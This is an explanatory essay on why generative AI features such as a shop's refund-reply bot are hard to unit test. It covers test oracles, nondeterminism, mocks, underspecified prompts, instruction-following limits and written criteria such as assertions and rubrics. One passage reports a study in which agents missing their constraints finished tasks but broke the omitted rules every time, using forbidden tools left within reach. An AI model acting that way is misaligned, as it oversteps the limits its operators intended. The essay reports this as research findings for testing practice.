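# Why "write a good reply" resists unit testing: incomplete specifications for generative AI features

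## What a unit test needs and what a written reply does not give it

Many software products now contain language models that answer customers, summarise documents or draft messages. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing a likely next token given everything before it. A *generative feature* is a part of a product whose output such a model writes. It includes the instructions the model receives, the documents the product looks up for it and the ordinary code around it. Developers check ordinary code with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of software gives the expected result for a given input. The tests run after every change, and a failure can stop a release. Generative features are hard to test this way because a team can tell a model to "write a good reply" without anyone being able to say what a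 test should compare the reply with.

People who build and study generative AI features disagree about how to deal with incomplete specifications. Some want the team to write down criteria for quality. Others think the criteria only become clear after somebody reads many outputs, and a third group thinks part of the judgement can never be written down. They all face the same difficulty, which is easiest to see by looking at what a unit test needs.

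### The parts of a test

Mughal and Bilal's *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output it produces, and a *test oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function called `isLeapYear`, which should return true for every year divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years, but 1900 is not. A tester runs the function on 1900 and checks that it returns false. This check takes one line of code, called an *assertion*, which fails the test if its condition is false. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives a shorter example, `mult(2,3) == 6`, and splits it into running the program and comparing the result with an expected value.

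The leap-year comparison is easy because the tester knows the answer from the calendar rule before running anything. There is only one answer, a computer can compare it exactly, it does not depend on who is asking, and the function returns it every time. The rule also serves as a *specification*, an explicit description of intended behaviour that other people can inspect and test against. According to the textbook definition that Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) quote in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, a unit test is meant to show that a unit does *not* satisfy its specification, or that its structure departs from the design. The first of these requires a specification that the unit could violate.

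### A refund request on day 35

For example, an online shop gives refunds within 30 days. A customer writes 35 days after ordering to ask for a refund and says the parcel came late.

The shop's code looks up the order and the refund policy and puts both, with the customer's message, into a prompt template, which is a fixed text with gaps for the details that change. The template says the model answers customers on behalf of the shop and should write a good reply. The code then sends the finished prompt to a model with a few settings, such as a maximum length, and shows the customer whatever comes back. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) splits such a system into the component (usually the prompt or its template), the model and the configuration. It argues that changing any of these creates a new system that may behave differently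 on the same input. The program under test may therefore change even when the shop's own code has not.

The test has an input and a program that returns an output, but it is unclear which outputs the oracle should accept. One reply might decline the refund, explain the 30-day rule and offer store credit. Another might grant the refund as an exception because the customer did not cause the delay. A third might ask when the parcel arrived and pass the case to a colleague. A sensible support lead could approve any of them. The 35 days in this case exceed the policy's 30-day limit, but the prompt does not specify what the shop wants to happen when a parcel is late.

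### The oracle problem

Testers ran into this problem long before language models. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. An obvious example is a program somebody writes to find an answer they don't already know. In one respect, the refund reply is harder to test than a long numerical calculation, because the calculation has a correct result even if nobody knows it yet, while there is no single correct text for the reply.

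*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) is the standard treatment of the oracle problem, which it defines as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. An oracle *D* takes a record of a test (what the tester did and then observed) and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some records. The paper compares *D* with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know outside the most trivial cases. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*).

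Suppose the support lead writes one excellent answer to the day-35 customer, and the test requires exactly that text. This oracle is sound because it accepts only a good reply, but it is incomplete because it rejects every other good reply. Suppose instead that the test requires only the order number. If all good replies contain the order number, this oracle is complete, but it is unsound because it also accepts a message that gives the order number and insults the customer. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two mistakes that result. A miss is a test that passes although the program did something wrong, and a false alarm is a test that fails although the program behaved appropriately. Kaner therefore treats an oracle as a fallible aid to a decision. Adding assertions to the order-number test would catch more bad replies, but each addition risks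 rejecting some good ones.

Testers have partial substitutes for a full oracle. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles taken from a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which detect faults that are obvious in nearly any program, such as crashes. Only 56 addressed what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

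Some of this also applies to written replies. An implicit oracle can catch an empty reply. A metamorphic relation, which compares two related runs instead of checking one output against a known value, could require that the shop's decision stays the same when the customer's name changes. That test would be useful, but the code must first extract the decision from the prose, and a feature that wrongly refuses everybody would pass. When these methods are not enough, the last source of oracle information in the survey is a person, who may know informal expectations and norms that no document contains. People need time to write oracles and evaluate results, and much of the research the survey covers on human oracles tries to reduce that time.

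### Obstacles in the text itself

Unlike the leap-year test, which had an expected value before it ran, the shop's test has no expected text. The shop could pay the support lead to write one, but an answer to a day-35 request about a late parcel can't be used to check the reply to a day-31 request about a broken zip, and customers keep sending new combinations.

Even where a reference answer exists, a correct reply need not resemble it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may produce different and equally acceptable responses. Assertions then have to allow legitimate variation and still detect real failures. Exact comparison rejects legitimate variation. The usual alternative is to compare the gist and ignore the wording, but this does not fully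 solve the problem because, in the refund case, opposite decisions can both be acceptable.

Comparing the gist of two texts is hard to do in code. A check for the word "refund" passes both "we have issued your refund" and "we cannot issue a refund". A keyword check can also fail a correct answer that uses a synonym. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, give the example of a home assistant that must find the manual page about a blinking red light, where a keyword test fails because the manual says "flashing". A common alternative turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. As Kohl and colleagues note, this yields a score between -1 and 1, and somebody must then pick the threshold above which an answer counts as right. Choosing that threshold is a judgement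 about quality. A second language model can do the comparing instead, but then the team needs a reason to trust that model.

Whether a reply is acceptable also depends on context. Huo and colleagues observe that it may depend on the reader's role, for instance product manager or technical lead. The quality of the refund reply depends on facts outside its text, so an assertion that checks only the text cannot determine whether the reply is good. If the parcel arrived on day 33, the customer never had a chance to return anything in time, and a brisk paragraph about the 30-day rule is a poor answer. The same paragraph may be fair if the parcel arrived on day 6 when the shop had promised day 4.

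### When the same input gives different outputs

Developers usually notice a different obstacle first, which is that running the same test twice gives two different replies. This variation is partly deliberate. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time.

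In practice the text can still change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A busy server processes many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

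The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The effect is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt run in five batch conditions on a smaller model, where only the batch of eight gave a different text from the prompt run alone, starting at token 58. Sending requests one at a time doesn't guarantee identical output either, since *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that reusing stored work from an earlier request can also change the result. This undermines ordinary testing habits because, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, regression suites, the tests that look for things a change has broken, rely on the prompt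 and settings fixing the output.

Engineers can remove the variation, however. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator deals with the deliberate randomness, while calculation routines that give the same result regardless of the batch deal with the numerical variation. With such routines installed, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions were identical. But the routines are slower. In the lab's trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of its two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program, and let users fix a seed for each request even above temperature 0. A company that uses a vendor's model depends on the vendor to offer something similar.

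Suppose the shop makes its server deterministic, so that every run of the day-35 message produces exactly the same refusal. The developer can then write an exact-match test to check whether the refusal has changed since last week, but not whether the shop should have refused. Mughal and Bilal make the general point that oracles derived from a program's present behaviour catch later changes but not existing faults. The Feynman texts are a small illustration. Both versions are true, because Queens is in New York City, and making the server deterministic settles which one appears but not which one is better. Huo and colleagues treat the oracle problem and non-determinism as separate challenges, although the two tend to occur together and people often blame non-determinism for trouble caused by the oracle problem.

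Even if a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, testing that prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to different wording. The next customer will phrase the complaint differently, and Dobslaw and colleagues cite work in which subtle changes to a prompt inverted the model's response.

### Counting passes

If a team does have a standard, run-to-run variation becomes a problem of counting. Say the support lead reads each reply and marks it acceptable or not, and say the feature is acceptable 95% of the time on each of 20 test messages. Each test runs once, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 20 pass is

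0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The suite fails nearly two times out of three even when nobody has changed anything. For it to pass 95% of the time, each reply would have to be acceptable about 99.7% of the time. Developers call tests that pass and fail without cause flaky, and a natural response is to run each one three times and take the majority result. That raises the suite's chance of passing to about 86%, but it also hides real faults. A feature that gives one customer in five a bad reply passes a best-of-three test about 90% of the time.

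Dobslaw and colleagues recommend making the repetition explicit. They distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which runs the same test many times and combines the verdicts. How to combine them depends on how strict the requirement is. A test for a required data format should pass only if no run violates the format, while a test for politeness might need only a majority of runs to pass. The three open-source testing tools they examined in 2025 (Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard) had no method for combining repeated runs of the same input.

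Repetition gives an estimate, and small samples give rough ones. Suppose 45 of 50 replies pass. The observed rate *p* is 0.9 and the sample size *n* is 50. A standard formula for the range of true rates compatible with such a result, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives roughly 79% to 96%. So the team cannot tell whether its feature fails about one customer in five or fewer than one in twenty. With 450 passes in 500 the range narrows to between 87% and 92%, but somebody has had to judge ten times as many replies. For rules that must never break, even a perfect score is thin evidence: a feature that promises an unauthorised refund 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 runs without doing it once.

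The formula takes the support lead's marks as given. A stricter lead, who thinks the answer on day 35 is simply no, might accept only 12 of the same 50 replies, and the interval around 12 in 50 would be just as valid mathematically.

### Replacing the model with a fake

Most teams that write unit tests for generative features avoid these problems by replacing the model with a mock. Programmers have long used mocks, which accept the same calls as a real component and return whatever answer the test prescribes. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, list the advantages of a mocked model: it behaves the same way every time, returns instantly and costs nothing per token. The software company GitLab tells its developers, in its guide *Testing AI features*, to always mock calls to outside AI providers in unit tests, for speed and reliability.

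Hasan and colleagues give an example of such a test. The function it tests calls OpenAI's service to turn the words "Panda emoji" into a list of numbers. The test intercepts the request before it leaves the machine, supplies a stored response with a success code, and checks that a result exists and that the list is not empty. The outcome does not depend on what OpenAI's model would have returned. It is a sound test of the code that sends requests and unpacks answers, which is worth testing because it does break.

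Kohl and colleagues go further with a driver-assistance prototype. They script the model's first steps with a mock to bring the conversation to the state they want, then switch to the real model when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test checks the *trace*, the full record of the interaction, to confirm that the system looked up free appointments and booked one with the right identifier and reason. According to a comment in the code, the text response does not need testing because the test checks whether the model invoked the right tools. That is reasonable for booking a tyre change, because the appointment is most of what the driver wants. A shop can similarly check whether a refund feature opened the correct order or issued a payment, but the customer on day 35 mainly receives a text, which this kind of test does not check.

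A fully mocked test of the refund feature would feed in the customer's message, have the fake model return a fixed sentence, and confirm that the sentence reaches the screen. It could also confirm that the code fetched the policy and handled the provider failing to answer. If a developer then changed the instruction from "write a good reply" to "write a rude reply", the test would still pass unless it also inspected the prompt, because the fake model returns the same sentence whatever the prompt contains. The test would also pass after the provider updated the real model. Hasan and colleagues give an invented example in which a home assistant switches on the lights when somebody complains of the dark, but after an unannounced update it asks whether it should.

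Hasan and colleagues surveyed 39 open-source frameworks for building AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions) and 439 applications. They found that more than 70% of testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows. The part that runs on the model received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in around 1% of tests. The figures come from samples of test code in public repositories, so they exclude checks done by hand or in private systems. Hasan and colleagues call this pattern rational but incomplete, which seems fair, because developers test the parts for which they have oracles (ways to tell whether an output is correct).

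GitLab keeps some end-to-end tests that call real providers, but advises using them sparingly because they are slow and providers have outages. For these tests, the guide recommends checking elements that GitLab controls, such as the chatbot's name, and not the AI-generated content. In the refund case, such a test would confirm that a message from the shop's assistant appeared under the customer's complaint. The test would pass whether the message granted the refund, refused it or promised a discount that does not exist.

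## What a prompt leaves out and how models fill the gaps

The shop's prompt doesn't mention late parcels, but the customer on day 35 still gets an answer. The model fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely, and the developer may never learn that there was a choice. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term *underspecification* for when a prompt leaves out requirements that matter, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. A *requirement* states what the feature should do, usually in ordinary language, such as "tell the customer whether a late delivery extends the deadline".

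*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. The phrase "within 30 days" is ambiguous because the days could run from the order or from the delivery. If another line of the prompt starts the count at delivery, the model has what it needs to interpret the phrase. A policy that counts from the order date is unambiguous, but it may still omit what to do when the shop's own courier was late. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts ambiguous and missing information as two forms of underspecification. The difference matters in practice because a careful colleague can find an ambiguous phrase by reading the prompt, but the text won't show that a requirement is missing.

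### Why prompts start short

Developers leave things out partly on purpose, because they expect a model to use common sense as a new colleague would. Yang and colleagues describe how developers usually write a short prompt, look at some outputs, and add an instruction whenever one is wrong. This does little harm when someone uses a chatbot for a single task, because they can read the reply and ask again, but a product's prompt has to work for thousands of messages that the developer will never read.

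The routine only uncovers requirements that a handful of outputs happen to violate. In a travel assistant, for example, a reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests with domestic trips won't miss it. Dangerous suggestions may be rare but serious. Other faults are hard to see, such as an itinerary whose sights are too far apart. Yang and colleagues put this into a formula. To discover a missing requirement with probability *pₛ*, a developer must read about

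N = log(1 − pₛ) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

outputs. The three probabilities are that the requirement applies, that the output violates it when it applies, and that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of outputs, the model violates it half the time and the developer always notices, a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. Suppose instead that late parcels come up in 5% of the shop's messages, the model mishandles half of them and the developer spots half of the mistakes. The number rises to about 240, and the reading starts again after every change to the prompt or the model. The formula also assumes that the developer's idea of a mistake stays fixed, which it may not (researchers call the change *criteria drift*).

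### How often models guess right

Yang and colleagues used three tasks to measure what happens to requirements that a prompt omits: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gathered candidate requirements from published prompts, from brainstorming by GPT-4o and from GPT-4o's analysis of faulty outputs. Three annotators then marked the ones they thought important, which left 20 for each task. Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, and every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Each requirement had its own checker, either a short program or a language model following written steps. A person reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them, so checking errors probably explain little of the larger differences in the results.

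The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For format requirements, such as avoiding special characters, the share was 70.7%. Format requirements suit almost any answer, and Yang and colleagues suspect that providers train models to meet them. For conditional requirements, such as warning about weather that could close a route, the share was only 22.9%. Even this figure is inflated, because the checkers counted a conditional requirement as met wherever it did not apply. The day-35 case depends on a conditional requirement about what to do if the parcel was late.

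Developers do not seem good at predicting which instructions a model needs. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told to, so many of those instructions were probably redundant. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set.

Even when a model guessed an unstated requirement correctly, changes elsewhere in the prompt could make it stop meeting that requirement. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt contained, the rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as the rate for a stated one. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. With conflicting requirements removed, the standard deviation was 0.8% for stated requirements and over 7% for unstated ones. So if the shop adds a sentence about tone, its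 replies might stop mentioning the return address, even though nobody changed anything about returns.

### Regressions after a model update

The same thing can happen when the provider changes the model. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left a requirement's results stable or improved them. But results for 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, nearly twice the share among stated ones. Moving from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, results got worse by more than 20% for 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones.

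A plausible reason is that providers train new versions to follow instructions more closely, which preserves the behaviour a prompt specifies, while the model's default behaviour can still change. Teams struggle to catch these regressions because they seldom write tests for behaviour they never asked for. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a list of requirements that covers more than the prompt does, and checking the whole list after each change.

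### Why stating everything did not work

Models follow requirements less reliably when the prompt contains the whole list. Given one requirement at a time, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 together met 98.7% on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. The shop wants each reply to meet all of its requirements. If failures were independent, no more than about 5% of GPT-4o's replies would meet all 19, since 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046.

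Some of the loss came from conflicting requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met the other by more than 5%. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow conflicted with asking for a description of the code's error handling. Other losses did not come from such conflicts. GPT-4o's rate of meeting the requirement "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity to follow many instructions at once.

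Extra detail can hurt in other ways too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which deleting a detail from a programming task turned Claude Sonnet 4's wrong solution into a correct one. In nine of them, a stated limit, such as one on the range of input values, had led the model to write an optimised solution with a bug.

Yang and colleagues next tried prompt optimisers, programs that propose new versions of a prompt and keep the ones that score better. Two existing optimisers gave mixed results, so the researchers built two that use the requirement checkers. COPRO-R rewrites the prompt and scores each version by how many requirements its outputs meet, whereas the original COPRO used a general grade from 1 to 10. The other leaves the wording alone and chooses which requirements to include, using the scores of earlier combinations to pick the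 next one to try (Bayesian optimisation). Starting from prompts with 19 requirements and using Llama 3.3, COPRO-R raised the average score by 5.8 points and the Bayesian optimiser raised it by 3.8. The Bayesian optimiser also shortened the prompts by more than 40%, and was most likely to drop format requirements.

The gains were uneven. On travel advice, both new optimisers added less than one point, well within the spread between prompts. When the researchers spent as much on the original COPRO as on COPRO-R for the code task, it came within 0.2% of COPRO-R's score. Both new optimisers also need a complete list of requirements with a working checker for each. They can help the shop word the rules it knows about, but they can't identify missing ones, such as a rule for late parcels.

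### Newer models and longer lists

The models in this experiment are several generations old. Newer ones follow more instructions at once, but they still have a limit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints and checked the results with ordinary code. A model's limit was the number of constraints at which it first failed to meet all of them in at least half of its attempts. The limit was two for GPT-5.2, six for Claude 4.7 Opus and seven for GPT-5.5. Planning before writing did not raise it, and self-correction or taking the best of five attempts raised it by only one or two constraints.

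Vasileva's constraints resemble puzzles, such as writing about renewable energy without the letter "e". Models can follow more rules at once when the rules are easier. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned a particular word. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 92%. With 40 rules the figures were 24% and 31%, and with 80 they were zero and 2%. Compliance collapsed at the same point whether the rules were presented as a list, a table or prose.

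The number of instructions a prompt can hold therefore depends heavily on how reliably the model follows each one. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the separate chances. As with the suite of 20 tests, a model that follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time will follow all of them in only about 36% of replies. If it follows each rule 99% of the time, that rises to about 82%.

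Tests with more realistic instructions support the same conclusion. Kutomanov (2026) reviews several in *Instruction Capacity*, including AdvancedIF, for which experts wrote dialogues with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues, according to a judge model (a language model that grades another's output). In programming, *ANCHOR* (2026) gave coding agents a checklist of engineering constraints with each task, and the best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, met every constraint on 19% of tasks. A modern model could probably follow a dozen plain rules about refunds, but it would be unwise to assume it could follow a hundred rules added to a prompt over two years of complaints.

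### Whether newer models guess better

A model can follow stated instructions well and still be poor at supplying missing ones. Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. They tested five models from 2026, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and kept to the original constraints, including any the researchers had removed.

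| What the task left out | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Needed context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't given the goal usually failed visibly, because the work did not get done. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as they did with full instructions, but broke the missing rules every time they finished. This result is weak evidence about everyday use, since the researchers deliberately placed tempting forbidden tools within reach. But the pattern fits the refund feature, which will produce a fluent, complete reply even if the prompt omits the rule about exceptions. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest average success rates when something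 was missing.

There is less evidence on newer models for written replies. Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model, and their results held.

Running a prompt several times and looking for disagreement often fails to reveal a gap. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a programming task that asks for the maximum value in a list of numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the task's hidden tests required the largest *integer*. Across three models, this kind of consistent misreading affected more than 10% of tasks in one standard benchmark, and more than half after the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. So 50 identical refusals on day 35 would not show that the prompt had specified what to do.

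### Asking instead of guessing

A model that lacks a crucial fact can ask for it, but older models rarely did. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly when asked to judge them, but even the model that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time when asked for answers. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models sought clarification even less often when given relevant documents, which is a concern for a feature that always puts the order and the policy into the prompt.

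Models from late 2025 ask clarifying questions more often, but their habits differ widely. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office, coding and tool-use tasks and let agents question a simulated user. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. How often a model asks also depends on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of trials on the office tasks in *LHAW*, while *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which drew on the same collection of tasks, reports 23%.

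Asking the user for missing information helps when they have it. In the tool-use tasks, asking raised the share that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts from 42% to 74%, compared with 100% when nothing was removed. But GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant material.

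A team can influence how often a model asks the user questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the answers improved its results less. Training can also help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when to ask. The agent asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly on about 84% of all instructions, vague or clear.

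When the model gets the missing information also matters. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. The performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39% across six tasks, because the models made early assumptions, attempted a full answer too soon and kept relying on that answer after better information arrived. If the refund feature needs the delivery date, it should get that date before drafting a decision.

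Agents are least likely to ask for missing information when it is a rule. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question their agents asked had been fully answered, success would have risen by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when the constraints were. The second gain was small mainly because the agents seldom asked about constraints. An agent can proceed without knowing that a rule exists, which is harder to do without a goal.

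Even if a model's reply included a question about the rule, that question would go to the customer. The customer can say when the parcel arrived, but has no authority to decide whether the shop makes exceptions for late deliveries, and would presumably say yes. Only someone at the shop can decide that, and somebody there has to think of the question first.

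## The case for writing quality down as criteria

Some people think somebody at the shop should answer the open question about late parcels and write the answer down. They regard "write a good reply" as unfinished work. If a manager asked a programmer to "calculate a good discount", the programmer would ask which customers should get one and how large it should be, and the answers would become the specification. With a language model, the team has to raise such questions itself.

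Supporters of written criteria also argue that "good" usually covers several properties, most of which are easier to check separately. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* uses the example of ThemeBuilder, which takes a company's name, description, audience and tone and returns a motto and a colour palette. Nobody could write a unit test for "a good theme", but ordinary code can check that the output has the right format, that the motto is short and that the colours have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. Deciding whether the motto is toxic and whether the theme suits the brand still takes judgement, but these are much smaller questions. Written rules can contain mistakes too. In the guide, the motto must be under six words, but a comment in the sample code allows six. Anyone who reads both can see the mismatch and fix it, which is harder when a rule is unwritten.

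### Narrowing what the feature may say

The most drastic way to make replies testable is to limit which replies can occur. Google did this in its Inbox email app with a feature that suggested three short answers to an incoming message. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google first trained a neural network on real email to write answers word by word. Real email contains answers such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", so a likely answer is not always one Google would want to suggest. Banning particular words would not have solved this, because there are too many ways to be rude or over-familiar.

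The team therefore built a list of permitted answers and had the network choose from it. They started with a few million sentences common in email and grouped them by meaning. An algorithm spread labels from a few hand-picked examples to similar sentences, and human raters checked whether answers belonged in their groups. No two of the three suggestions could have the same meaning, and if the top suggestions included a clear yes but no negative answer, the system replaced the last one with a no. A separate model filtered out messages that needed no reply, asked open-ended questions or touched on sensitive topics. The system offered suggestions for about 11% of messages and assisted with 10% of the replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

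With a closed list, a team can inspect the possible replies before release and then only has to test whether the system picks a suitable one. Smart Reply users also checked every answer, since nothing went out until they tapped a suggestion. The engineers could count those taps, and the click rate fell by about 7.5% when they switched off the rules on variety. A refund feature that answers customers directly has no one checking each reply before it goes out.

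A closed list also misses much of what people write. In a sample of 10 million email replies of at most ten tokens, more than 40% occurred only once, and a refund letter is far longer than ten tokens. The shop could still use a closed list for part of the reply. The support lead could approve one paragraph for granting a refund, one for refusing it and one for passing the case to a colleague. The model would choose a paragraph and write only the opening. Every promise would come from approved text, although a customer with two problems might get a stiff letter.

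### Assertions and a rule for late parcels

If the shop prefers freely written replies, it can have the model return a record with separate fields for the decision, the refund amount and the message. Code can then read the decision directly instead of inferring it from the word "refund" in the message.

To check the decision, the code needs a rule. Suppose the support lead decides that a late delivery extends the deadline by the number of days the parcel was late. If the shop promised delivery by day *p* and the parcel arrived on day *a*, the last day for a refund is

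30 + max(0, a − p).

If the shop promised delivery on day 4 and the parcel came on day 12, the deadline moves to day 38, and a customer who writes on day 35 gets a refund. If the parcel came on day 6, the deadline is day 32, and the same customer is refused one. The tester can work out the correct decision before running the model, as with leap years.

The refund example is perhaps the best argument for written criteria. Much of the difficulty was a missing business rule, but the decision looked like a matter of judgement because it was hidden in prose. Now that the rule exists, ordinary code can make the decision and the model can explain it to the customer.

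The shop can then write assertions such as these:

```python
assert reply.decision == expected_decision(order)
assert reply.refund_amount in (0, order.amount_paid)
assert order.number in reply.message
assert all(link in APPROVED_LINKS for link in find_links(reply.message))
assert len(reply.message.split()) <= 150
```

These checks are fast, take little compute, and return the same result every time. They can also run on live replies, so that a message with an unapproved link goes to a colleague instead of the customer. Forbidden promises are harder to catch in code. A check that every sum of money in the message appears in the order record would catch an invented £10 voucher, but not the sentence "we will make it up to you". The assertions also don't show that the message states the same decision as the decision field.

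### Comparing related runs

Metamorphic relations, which compare two related runs, are useful where the shop has no rule. For example, the shop may never have decided how much store credit to offer as a goodwill gesture, but it can still require that a customer who writes "parcel late want money back" gets the same offer as one who writes two polite paragraphs about the same order. The test rewords the request, runs both versions and compares the offers.

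Other pairs should give different results. If the tester changes only the arrival date, from day 12 to day 6, the decision should change from a refund to a refusal. This test catches a feature that refuses everybody, which the rewording test would miss.

Random variation complicates these comparisons. If the feature offers credit in 90% of runs on a particular case, two runs with exactly the same wording will disagree

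2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the time. A team should therefore run the original wording against itself first. Only disagreement beyond that level suggests that the wording made a difference.

### Checklists and weighted rubrics

Some properties of the message can be judged only by a reader. A checklist breaks them into yes-or-no questions. Chrome for Developers points out that a team can measure the same criterion in more than one way, for example by asking whether a motto is on-brand or by rating how on-brand it is from 1 to 5. A scale can record more detail, but two graders may disagree about what a 3 means. Graders can also interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression, according to assessment research cited in *ExecRubrics* (2026). A grader is more likely to rely on a general impression when asked "Is the reply empathetic?" than when asked "Does the reply apologise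 for the late delivery?"

A plain checklist treats every item as equally important, so forgetting to apologise costs as much as forgetting to say how to return the item. A weighted *rubric* gives each criterion a number of points and subtracts points for things the reply should not do. For the customer whose parcel came on day 12, the support lead might write this one:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
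| Gives the late delivery as the reason a refund is still possible | +10 |
| Says plainly that the shop will refund the order | +8 |
| Explains how to send the item back | +6 |
| Apologises for the late delivery | +4 |
| Says when the money should arrive | +2 |
| Offers compensation that the policy does not provide | −10 |
| Suggests that the delay was the customer's fault | −6 |
| Quotes policy that does not apply to this order | −3 |

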